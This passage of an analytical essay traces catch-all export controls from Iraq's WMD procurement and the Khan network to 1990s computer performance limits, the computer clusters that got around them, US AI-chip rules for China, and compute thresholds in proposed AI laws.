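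It is less clear whether member states would have to use the new powers. The Commission's impact assessment says they would be obliged to adopt measures against unlisted chemicals in external trade, which 18 of 25 authorities supported. But the explanation accompanying the proposal describes these measures, such as temporary detention, as tools for national authorities to use "if they deem necessary". If the final law follows that wording, governments could decline to act against unlisted chemicals, as most did under the old clause.

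## How do catch-all clauses reach exports that are on no list?

Export law has an older and stronger catch-all clause than the one for drug precursors, which most EU member states neglected. Governments widely adopted the export clause after learning how Iraq had equipped its weapons programmes.

### What Iraq bought

Between the mid-1970s and 1990, more than 200 foreign suppliers provided major equipment, technology and materials for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, according to the UN inspectors' *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (UNMOVIC, 2005). Only some of the suppliers knew what the goods were for. Until the mid-1980s there were no international controls on most of what they sold.

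Governments then began to draw up common lists. The Australia Group did so for chemical and biological items from 1985, and the Missile Technology Control Regime for missiles from 1987. Iraq acknowledged that these lists hindered its weapons programs. It ran short of precursors for chemical weapons and failed to buy fermentation equipment for a biological weapons plant.

Iraq also adapted by moving many of its purchases to countries without controls. State companies in the oil industry bought chemicals under civilian cover, and brokers in third countries supplied false certificates naming someone else as the user. Iraq obtained more than 1,000 tons of precursors through such channels, though UNMOVIC notes that the long chains of middlemen made purchases much more expensive. For biological weapons, Iraq largely took equipment that civilian facilities had bought earlier for legitimate purposes,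 so no check at the time of export would have found anything wrong with those sales.

*Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright, 2001) describes how Iraq's nuclear programme ordered components for 50 gas centrifuges, which it wanted for enriching uranium, from four firms in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Each firm received drawings of individual components. Iraq had also ordered machine tools from some of the firms, and told those firms that the components were samples for checking the tools' output.

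Gaps in the lists only partly explain how Iraq obtained dual-use goods. American officials approved 771 licences for dual-use exports to Iraq in the 1980s. *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a report by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, says that front companies for every known Iraqi nuclear, chemical and missile site bought American computers. Officials may still approve a sale that a catch-all clause brings to their attention.

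An older American clause did stop one order. In 1989 Consarc, a New Jersey company, told the Commerce Department it planned to sell Iraq a high-performance furnace that could aid a nuclear programme. Iraq said it wanted this furnace and three others to make artificial limbs for war victims. The department replied that Consarc needed no licence, according to Milhollin (1990) in *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*.

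In June 1990 COCOM, the Western countries' export-control group, removed 30 items from its industrial list, as the House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* records. Furnaces of the kind Consarc was almost ready to ship came off the American list on 1 July. The government could then require a licence only under a clause covering exports that the seller "knows or has reason to know" will help make nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department invoked that clause in a letter to Consarc that month, and the White House blocked the sale.

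Milhollin campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons and wanted the Commerce Department to lose its licensing role, but his objections to the clause are convincing. The government knew about the furnace only because Consarc had come forward. If Iraq had ordered the next one from another company, that company would have received no letter and might never have contacted Washington. The clause also forced the government to declare that Iraq was building a bomb, an accusation it would have been slower to make against a friendly country. Two of the other furnaces were in Scotland, and he thought British officials could not legally have stopped them without the UN embargo that followed the invasion of Kuwait.

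### From an American clause to an international one

The United States had applied a catch-all clause to nuclear uses since the early 1980s. On 13 December 1990, the White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended the idea to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons (*Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater*, 1990). *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* (Bush, 1991) described three regulations. One raised the number of chemical weapons precursors under near-worldwide control from 11 to 50, and another required licences for certain equipment going to 28 destinations. The third, then still a proposal, was the catch-all clause, which would cover exports that were on no list.

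Brian Nilsson, a Commerce Department official, gives a plausible account of the initiative's origins in *"Catch All" Controls* (2000). The government was shortening its lists as the Cold War ended, just as it discovered that Iraq had used unsophisticated dual-use goods to make weapons. It processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. By then over 95% of American exports were unlisted items, and the clause let officials keep some control over them without licensing each sale. Aoi (2016), in *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions*, less plausibly attributes the initiative to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which came a year later.

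The United States also used catch-all controls for Iraq after the 2003 war. To speed up reconstruction, a July 2004 rule in the Federal Register (2004) generally removed the licensing requirement for unlisted goods going to Iraq, but it kept the controls on dangerous uses and users.

American officials pressed other governments to follow, because a buyer refused in one country could try another. In a statement in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1991), the White House concluded from experience in the Gulf that export controls work best when countries impose them together. Germany already had a broader clause than the American one, covering all its dual-use exports, not only those for weapons of mass destruction. The EU's first common regulation on dual-use goods, in December 1994, included a catch-all clause, and in 2000 the EU added one for military uses.

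The export control regimes, informal groups of supplier countries that agree on common lists, took longer. The Australia Group adopted a catch-all provision in 2002, the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2003 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM, agreed on a narrower one for military goods in 2003. None of these groups can bind an exporter directly, so each member country must write the clause into its own law.

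### How the clause works

If an ordinary industrial pump is on no list, an American company can usually export it without a licence, unless the buyer or the use is prohibited. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, restricts exports for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons uses, and for nuclear propulsion of ships. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) added military-intelligence uses.

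Under these rules, a company's knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer knowledge if the company deliberately avoids the facts. Nilsson explains that an exporter must therefore apply for a licence if it has reason to believe that a pump will go to a weapons programme, even if nobody has said so.

Most sellers know little about their customers, so the government publishes "red flags", or warning signs. Nilsson gives the example of a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. (In 2025 the bureau issued similar guidance on chips used to train AI.) *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, reproduces the government's December 1993 guidance on how firms should respond to red flags. If there are none, the firm may accept what the customer tells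 it. If there are any, the firm must ask questions, and it should hold the sale and tell the government unless the answers explain the red flags. The firm may not tell its staff to avoid awkward information, and the whole company can be treated as knowing what one employee knows.

The government may also tell the company directly, by private letter or public announcement, that it needs a licence. Officials introduced these notices because exporters had complained that they couldn't tell which customers worried the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence for any item by giving notice of an "unacceptable risk" of military use in a few countries, including China and Belarus. Once notified, the exporter needs a licence whatever it thinks of the customer.

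The Commerce Department may still approve a licence application. It consults other departments, usually Defense, Energy and State, and they consider whether the item suits its stated purpose, how much it could contribute to a weapon and how likely someone is to divert it. An exporter who ships without a required licence risks a civil fine of $300,000 (adjusted upwards for inflation) or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million. The bureau can also bar a company from exporting.

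Article 4 of EU Regulation 2021/821 uses the same elements but gives the exporter's knowledge a different effect.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The authorities have notified the exporter | Licence required | Licence required |
| The exporter knows of the prohibited use | Licence required | Exporter must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence |
| The exporter has only grounds for suspicion | May count as knowledge | Licence required only if national law says so |
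| Military uses | Countries named in the regulations | Countries under an arms embargo |
| Penalties | Set by federal law | Set by each member state |

The European version is more predictable for an honest firm, because once the firm reports what it knows, an official must decide. It is also less uniform, because two firms in different member states may have different duties even if they have the same suspicion about the same customer. The division between notice and knowledge goes back to the negotiations of the early 1990s. Germany wanted the broader test but, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, seemed ready to accept a European rule based on notice alone.

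The EU's text is particularly thorough about components. Its military clause covers unlisted goods that someone will build into a weapon, and equipment for producing one. Another clause covers parts for military goods that left the EU without permission. American law focuses more on people. Nilsson notes that its limits on what Americans may do for weapons programmes apply even to goods of foreign origin.

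### When is a part "specially designed"?

American law has a separate test for parts, based on how a part was developed and what else it fits. Many entries on the export lists cover a finished item and any part "specially designed" for it. The regulations long had no general definition of that phrase, so a cautious exporter might have treated every bracket in a fighter aircraft as controlled. A two-step definition took effect in October 2013, during a reform that moved many military parts from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more flexible one.

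The definition starts broad, covering any item whose development gave it the properties responsible for the performance described in the list. It also covers any part, component, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item.

It then exempts many of the parts it initially covered. Screws, washers, springs and similar items are exempt whatever product they fit. So is a part that officials have formally classified as unlisted, or one equivalent to a part in an ordinary product that has reached production. A part is also exempt if its maker developed it for general use, or for both listed and unlisted products.

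The first step would catch a hypothetical valve made for the cooling system of a listed armoured vehicle, because it is a part for a listed item. If the manufacturer already sells the same valve for an unlisted farm tractor, the second step releases it because it has an ordinary equivalent. The valve stays released even if engineers move the bolt holes to fit the armoured vehicle, because a change of form made only for fit doesn't count.

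Now suppose the company strengthens the valve to withstand twice the pressure. It no longer performs like the tractor valve, so it can't be released from control on that ground. The company can still get it released with documents from the time of development showing that it meant the stronger valve for tractors too. Without such records, the valve stays controlled, though it may be released later if a tractor maker starts using it in a model in production.

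Finding an ordinary customer for a part can therefore take it off the list, much as a longer barrel made Thompson/Center's pistol kit lawful. A valve released this way is usually unlisted, but under a second rule the company still needs a licence if it knows that the buyer will use the valve in a missile.

### American parts inside foreign products

A buyer might also get controlled parts by buying a foreign machine that contains them. The United States claims authority over such a machine if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few destinations such as Iran. The 25% figure dates from a 1988 trade act. For some sensitive items, any amount of controlled American content is enough.

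If a European machine sells for $100,000 and contains $20,000 worth of controlled American parts, those parts make up 20% of its price. American law would cover a sale to Iran, and the manufacturer would need an American licence if that item requires one, but the law would not ordinarily cover a sale to a country with the 25% threshold. Only parts that would need a licence for the destination count, so the same machine's share can vary from one destination to another.

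This is easy to calculate, but value is a poor measure of importance. A $200 chip may be the one part a buyer can't get elsewhere, yet it would be only 2% of the value of a $10,000 instrument. The rule also encourages foreign manufacturers to replace American parts. The US government has responded with further rules that cover some foreign goods containing no American parts, if they were made with specified American technology, software or equipment. It applied one of these rules to Russia in February 2022.

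### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In a 1999 interview quoted by Albright, Khan said the programme had bought its equipment mainly through companies abroad, including some in Japan and Singapore, which charged commissions of 15% to 25%.

His network used a similar method for its customers. It ordered components for Libya from a factory in Malaysia and other equipment from workshops in Turkey and South Africa, using Dubai as a trading hub. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a German ship diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of the Malaysian parts. The factory's owners said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

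If they were telling the truth, a knowledge-based clause would have required them to act only if the order had raised a red flag. In any case, Malaysia had no general law on strategic exports until 2010. A list might have been more useful there than a catch-all clause, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group already listed centrifuge components by name. The clause matters more for the ordinary metal, motors and machine tools that such workshops need.

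The network put each stage under a different country's law, and no single government saw all the orders. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control exports that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The prosecutions that followed were modest. For example, two men involved in the South African work pleaded guilty and received suspended prison sentences.

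### Western electronics in Russian weapons

Russia is a harder test for catch-all clauses because many parts in its weapons are everyday electronics. In August 2022, researchers at RUSI, a London think tank, reported at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 Russian weapons and military systems. American export controls covered only about 80 of those kinds.

Catch-all clauses were already in force. The EU had imposed an arms embargo on Russia in 2014, so its military clause applied to any unlisted chip that an exporter knew was going into a Russian missile. Few exporters would have known that a chip was going into a missile, because they typically sold to a distributor, which sold to another company.

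After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, the United States, the EU and their partners stopped relying on the intended use of goods to decide which exports to Russia to control. They banned whole categories of goods or required licences for them, and later agreed on a list of 50 customs codes for the items Russian weapons makers needed most. Many of these goods had not needed a licence before. Checking a code on a customs form is quicker than finding out who will eventually use a chip, which may take months.

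Supplies continued through companies in countries such as China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. In October 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia had fired in one night contained 102,785 foreign-made components, or about 187 each. Ukraine has an interest in publicising such figures, and this one includes Chinese parts as well as Western ones. It counts individual parts, so it can't be compared with RUSI's 450 kinds of part. It also doesn't show when the parts left their country of origin or whether anyone broke the law. But investigators have found components made after the 2022 controls began, so the parts can't all have come from old stocks.

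The controls may still be useful despite this evidence. They were meant to make production slower and more expensive, and Iraq's experience suggests that a long chain of middlemen does raise costs. Counting parts in wreckage can't measure this effect, because it leaves out the weapons that Russia could not build.

Governments have also tried to put more responsibility on sellers. The EU now requires many exporters of sensitive goods to include a contract term forbidding resale to Russia. The term gives the exporter a reason to check for resale and grounds for ending the contract, although a distributor that intends to break the law will sign anyway.

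### Objections from traders, and the replies

Samuel Evans, in *Revising export control lists* (2014), sets out three assumptions behind any export control system: that officials can define the items, know whom to keep them from, and control them. A catch-all clause depends much less than a list does on defining the items, but more on knowing whom to keep them from. Most complaints about catch-all clauses concern this second dependence.

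American exporters told the Office of Technology Assessment that the knowledge test required nearly all of them to investigate their customers, in effect doing intelligence work for the government. Criminal firms would not apply for licences, and many honest ones had never heard of the rule, so the careful firms lost business. Notices were also unfair, because the government sometimes warned one company about a customer and left its competitors free to keep selling to it. Commerce officials admitted this and promised to improve.

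Defenders replied that courts had not generally allowed unreasonable readings of "reason to know", and that nobody expected a seller of light bulbs to research its buyers. They argued that a company should not help a weapons programme merely because a competitor would. They also said that the clause let the government stop a dangerous sale that its lists had missed, and that firms that reported suspicious orders might reveal a programme nobody had known about. Nilsson conceded in 2000 that the controls had at times burdened government and industry, but argued that they would help greatly if all responsible countries adopted them.

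The defenders also pointed out that no firm seemed to have been penalised for failing to apply for a licence under the knowledge test. That was some comfort to exporters, but it also suggests that such cases are hard to prove. Public information on how often governments invoke the clauses is sparse, partly because notices can be private letters. Even a complete count would miss the sales that companies turned down on their own.

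A violation is easier to prove when the rule names the buyer, because prosecutors have to show what the seller's employees knew about the customer rather than what they knew about a future weapon. The bureau keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for goods they could otherwise buy freely. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian software company, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university on that list. Staff at its Chinese subsidiary had dealt with the university under another name.

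A list of company names has the same weakness as other lists, because a company can change its name or set up a subsidiary. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended that change for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

In the early 1990s, the National Association of Manufacturers wanted to replace the knowledge test with one published list of all controlled products, countries and users. Exporters would then have known exactly which exports were controlled. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that publishing the list could expose intelligence sources, implicate innocent firms and prompt front companies to reappear under new names. European officials face much the same problem when they decide how widely to share their watchlist of drug precursors.

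The same study considered having companies report sales of certain goods instead of seeking permission for them. Analysts could then look for combinations of purchases that suggested a weapons programme, even if every sale was innocent by itself. Iraq's centrifuge orders might have shown up this way if Germany, Britain and Switzerland had pooled their reports. Companies would have faced fewer delays than under licensing, but more of them would have had to file reports, and some feared the data would reveal their customers to competitors.

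## What happened when export law capped computers and buyers linked smaller ones?

In the 1990s, American export law required a licence to send any single computer above a performance limit to certain countries. A buyer there who could not get a licence could order several slower machines, each of them lawful, and link them into a cluster that shared the work on one problem. Computers can be combined this way because each one works on its own, whereas a centrifuge part is useless without the others. The export limit is the closest precedent for a legal cap on the computing power of individual AI systems.

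### The limits of the 1990s

In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating depended heavily on the processor's clock speed. It did not account for how fast a machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors.

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a study the department paid for, tried to work out where to set the limit. They argued that controls made sense only if some important military problems needed fast computers, if hostile countries had the skills to work on those problems, and if governments could actually control the machines. They put the lowest level that governments could control at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. Manufacturers sold small machines below that level in large numbers through dealers, so no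 single company could follow each one from factory to user. The military uses they worried about began at around 7,000 MTOPS for weapons research and 10,000 for operations.

A workable limit had to lie between those two levels, and the gap was closing. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower level to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000. By then, any limit low enough to cover the first group of military uses would also have covered machines that nobody could control.

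In January 1996 the government set the limit at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, and at 2,000 for military buyers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford study lacked evidence for its claim that such computers were uncontrollable, and that the restricted countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. But the study's forecast was roughly right. By late 2000 the government expected an ordinary four-processor machine to reach 24,000 MTOPS.

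The government raised the limit as computers on the market got faster. In August 2000 it raised the limit from 20,000 to 28,000 MTOPS because it expected a mass-market machine of 26,000 within months. In January 2002 it raised the limit again, from 85,000 to 190,000. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the limit had by then risen nearly a thousandfold in eight years. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the 190,000 figure on the market and on what they could control, not on what the machines could do for a foreign army. Computers at or below that limit met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs.

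A buyer could also get around the limit by adding processors later. The House Select Committee's chapter *Concerns Over High Performance* records a Defense Department warning that a customer might declare a machine below 7,000 MTOPS and then upgrade it with processors rated below 2,000 MTOPS, which nobody had to report.

### Clusters overtake the limit

The 1995 study gave clusters little attention, but described how restricted countries were already combining processors. India's weather bureau had received an American Cray supercomputer in 1986, with safeguards that kept other scientists away from it. Indian engineers then built their own machines from commercially available processors, and in 1992 introduced the Param 8600, which could use 64 of them. Soviet engineers had tried since the 1960s to make up for weak processors by combining them, but produced few usable machines.

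By 2000, linking smaller computers no longer required a national programme. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President had just announced. Universities around the world taught the necessary programming, and much of the software was free. One Indian centre on the Commerce Department's Entity List advertised its clusters. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines.

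Networking computers into a cluster added 10% to 30% to their price, and the best clusters performed only about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. GAO took these figures from an analysis by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

Suppose a Chinese buyer in late 2000 wanted to exceed 28,000 MTOPS using machines rated at 24,000. As a rough stand-in for Livermore's estimate, suppose a cluster keeps a third of its machines' combined rating. Three machines would give 24,000, the same as one machine alone, and four would give 32,000, which passes the limit. For the four-machine cluster, the buyer would pay 4.4 to 5.2 times the price of one machine and get a third more performance. Nine machines would give 72,000, about the level of the largest clusters GAO described. If the cluster kept 80% of the combined rating, two machines would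 pass the limit.

A fixed percentage is too simple here, as it is in the combination formula. If 10 hours of a 100-hour calculation cannot be divided among machines, nine machines need 20 hours to finish it even with no communication losses, and adding more can never bring the time below 10 hours. Some military calculations were of this kind, and GAO's experts mentioned battlefield work that needs very rapid answers. Limits on single machines could still be useful for those problems.

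Clusters were also harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. GAO thought this would matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap.

Government departments disagreed about what clustering meant for export controls. The State Department held that it had made fast computers uncontrollable. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single machine of the same nominal power. In 2002 GAO used the Defense Department's view to object to the higher limit, which would let countries buy machines that they had struggled to build. Both departments could have been right, since buyers who get around a control may still spend more money and time. But the government had never worked out which countries could use clusters for which weapons, so it could not say whether the added expense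 and delay justified the controls. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) had judged that controls were still viable but had become much weaker.

GAO listed twelve alternatives without endorsing any, and most did not address clusters. One was to rate a computer by the most powerful configuration it could hold, so that a machine with four processor slots would count as having four processors even if the seller shipped it with one. That would have stopped buyers from getting around the cap by adding processors, but they could still have linked whole machines. Another was to control the switches and cards that join computers. Officials thought it was too late for that, because factories around the world already made them.

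### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance, or APP, which members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on the year before. According to Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), an exporter finds the peak rate at which each processor does 64-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies it by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in some supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. The exporter then adds up the results:

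APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

Here *R* is a processor's rate and *W* is its weight. The total is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new limit for countries such as China was 0.75 WT.

Under export law, processors joined by specially designed hardware count together, but computers joined by an industry-standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand do not. A cluster on a standard network has the rating of its fastest single computer, however many computers it contains.

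In the guide's examples, one processor with a rate of 0.0052 trillion operations a second has an APP of 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 such processors and a proprietary network rates 6.39 WT, more than eight times the limit. An Ethernet cluster of 1,024 computers with four such processors each also has 4,096 processors, but it rates 0.00624 WT, less than 1% of the limit. The Cray was more useful except for work that needs little communication between processors, but its advantage was far smaller than the thousandfold difference in ratings.

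The guide says that this treatment of clusters followed past practice under the old measure. It was probably the only practical choice, because a company selling one server could not know how many others the customer would buy, and every server might have needed a licence if standard networks had counted. The new measure was simple to calculate and singled out the specialised machines that could still be controlled. The government had in effect stopped trying to control the rest. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of the 29 computers licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 could now go to such countries without a licence.

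APP also counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. That suited weapons simulations, but AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a chip could be excellent for AI and still have a low APP rating.

### The first AI chip rule

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a new measure that applied to the chip instead of the computer. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and its operations per second (in trillions), multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handled, came to at least 4,800. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists a companion category for products that contain such chips, so a buyer could not avoid the rule by ordering a finished server.

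The second condition was about clustering. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and the chips spend more time waiting if the links are slow. In terms of the combination formula, the rule was meant to reduce the fraction of capacity that an assembly keeps.

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, had a chip, the A100, that met both conditions. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links ran at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with the same processing power but links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a version of the faster H100 with slower links, the H800. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, the slower links were enough to take these versions outside the rule.

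The 2022 rules also covered assembled machines. They defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet. An exporter needed a licence for many otherwise uncontrolled items if it knew that they would go into such a machine in China. Unlike the old rating, this rule covered clusters of permitted chips, but like other catch-all clauses, it depended on the exporter's knowledge. It also depended on volume, so a builder could presumably avoid the definition by spreading the same chips through a larger building.

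### Why the next rule measured density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the bureau wanted to limit China's use of AI and supercomputing for advanced weapons and surveillance without unduly interfering with trade. The revised rule dropped the interconnect test. It uses two numbers: total processing performance, which is essentially the 2022 figure for processing, and performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The limits for data-centre chips are as follows.

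| Total processing performance | Density at which the rule applies |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| under 1,600 | none |

The A800 and H800 now needed licences because their total performance exceeded 4,800 and the speed of their links no longer mattered.

The density test is aimed at buyers who would link many smaller chips. The H100 has a total performance of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. If the total performance limit of 4,800 were the only one, a manufacturer could divide the design into four chips of about 3,950 each and sell them freely to a buyer who could link them. But each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and the rule would cover it. To sell a chip of 3,950 without a licence, the manufacturer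 would have to bring its density below 1.6 by spreading it over some 2,470 square millimetres, about three times the area of the H100. The extra silicon would make the chip much more expensive.

The density test does not fully prevent division. An H100 divided into ten would yield chips with performance scores of about 1,580 each, too low for the rule to cover at any density. The test therefore raises the number of parts in this example from four to ten, so the buyer has to pay to connect more chips and loses more performance to communication between them.

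Gaming chips are another source of small parts, since the rule exempts chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored about 5,300, and the company introduced a slightly slower version for China that scored about 4,700. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, told the bureau that separating data-centre chips from consumer ones was "to some extent intractable".

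### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below the table's limits, with a total performance of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 and a density of 2.9 against 3.2. By total performance, a buyer needed seven H20s to match one H100. But the H20 could read its memory faster than an H100, and a chip running a model to answer users' questions often spends more time reading the model's parameters from memory than doing arithmetic. The rule did not measure memory speed, so it understated how well the H20 could do some of this work.

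In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia in a letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip with similar memory or interconnect speeds. The published limits did not cover the H20, so officials used their power to notify individual exporters. That summer they agreed to license H20 sales, with Nvidia to pay the government 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

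President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has nearly the same processing performance as the H100, more than three times the 4,800 limit. Under a January 2026 rule, the bureau reviews applications for chips of this class case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. A company's shipments of a product to China, measured in total processing performance, may not exceed half its shipments of that product to American customers. This limits the combined performance of the chips shipped, which the older computer controls never did, but the limit is very high for a popular chip.

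Members of Congress from both parties wanted tighter limits. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block chip sales much as it can block arms sales.

### Renting chips abroad

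A Chinese developer can also use a controlled chip without importing it, by renting time on one in Malaysia or the United States. Export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology, and the rented chip stays where it is. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not in itself an export. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

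The bureau's main power over rented chips again depended on what the supplier knew. Its May 2025 guidance warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer from China or certain other countries was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training an ordinary commercial model would not meet that description, even if an army later adopted the model.

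The Commerce Department also proposed in January 2024 requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models. A January 2025 rule would have gone further by capping the total computing power that most countries could import, typically at 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The cap would have limited the chips available to rent in each country as well as those for sale. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply.

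The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would let the government require licences for remote use of controlled items. Supporters argue that a ban on selling a chip makes little sense if the same customer can rent it. Cloud companies reply that a provider can see who is paying and cut them off, which a seller cannot do after shipping a chip. This is a good argument for renting over selling only if the provider knows its real customer. A developer could hire capacity through several subsidiaries and keep each contract below a reporting limit, as groups of buyers did with cold medicine.

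### Did weaker chips make up the difference?

Chinese developers have reduced the losses from slow links. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. To cope with the slower links, its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for communication, about 15%, and arranged the work so that chips exchanged less data. V3 was among the best openly available models of its time. This is strong evidence against the 2022 interconnect limit, but much weaker evidence against the 2023 rule, because the H800 was a powerful chip that the later rule would have stopped.

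The Chinese company Huawei linked 384 of its own processors in a system called CloudMatrix 384. Each processor was about a third as fast as the best Nvidia chip then on sale. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in April 2025 that the system could perform about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, against 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's leading 72-chip system. Huawei's system needed more than five times as many chips and about four times as much electricity. Both speeds are peak figures, so they leave out some of the losses from spreading a job over more chips.

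A country with plenty of electricity can accept that bargain if it has enough chips, but the United States has restricted the means of making them too. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* notes that the 2022 rules also restricted certain chipmaking equipment. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in saying that the controls worked, and outside estimates were higher, but even several times that number would have been well below Nvidia's output. In 2000 buyers could get as many ordinary computers as they could pay for, so they got around the limit by clustering them. If the chip shortage lasts, it will keep buyers from doing the same at the scale of the largest AI systems.

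Chinese developers have said they were short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. DeepSeek had little reason to advertise this shortage to customers, although companies may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weaker product.

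It is harder to say how much of the shortage the export controls caused. Chinese companies stockpiled chips before each rule took effect, and some used smuggled or rented ones, so a strong Chinese model does not prove that weak chips were enough to build it. Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Without better records of which chips trained which models, nobody can separate the effect of clever clustering from the effect of access to chips the rules were meant to keep out.

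## What do AI laws and proposed bans count?

Export officials can rate a chip before anyone buys it, because its speed and area don't change after it leaves the factory. AI models have no comparable agreed rating. Lawmakers have mostly counted the computation used to train a model, as a rough guide to what the model can do. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition.

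The European Union, California and New York use such counts to decide which developers have extra duties, but none of them bans a model simply for being too large. Several proposals would, and one also tries to count what happens when models work together.

### Aguirre's caps

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He uses "autonomy" to mean carrying out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight. A general system handles many kinds of task, including some that nobody trained it for, and an intelligent one matches human experts. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins,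 is intelligent but narrow.

The definition of autonomy in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* includes a system that "can easily be made to perform" long tasks. This resembles the ready-conversion test in gun law and has similar problems. Aguirre lists GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as an example of AI that is not autonomous, although hobbyists were giving it tools and a planning loop within weeks of its release. Those early agents worked badly, so he may be right about GPT-4, but whether a system meets the definition depends on the scaffold around the model as well as the model itself.

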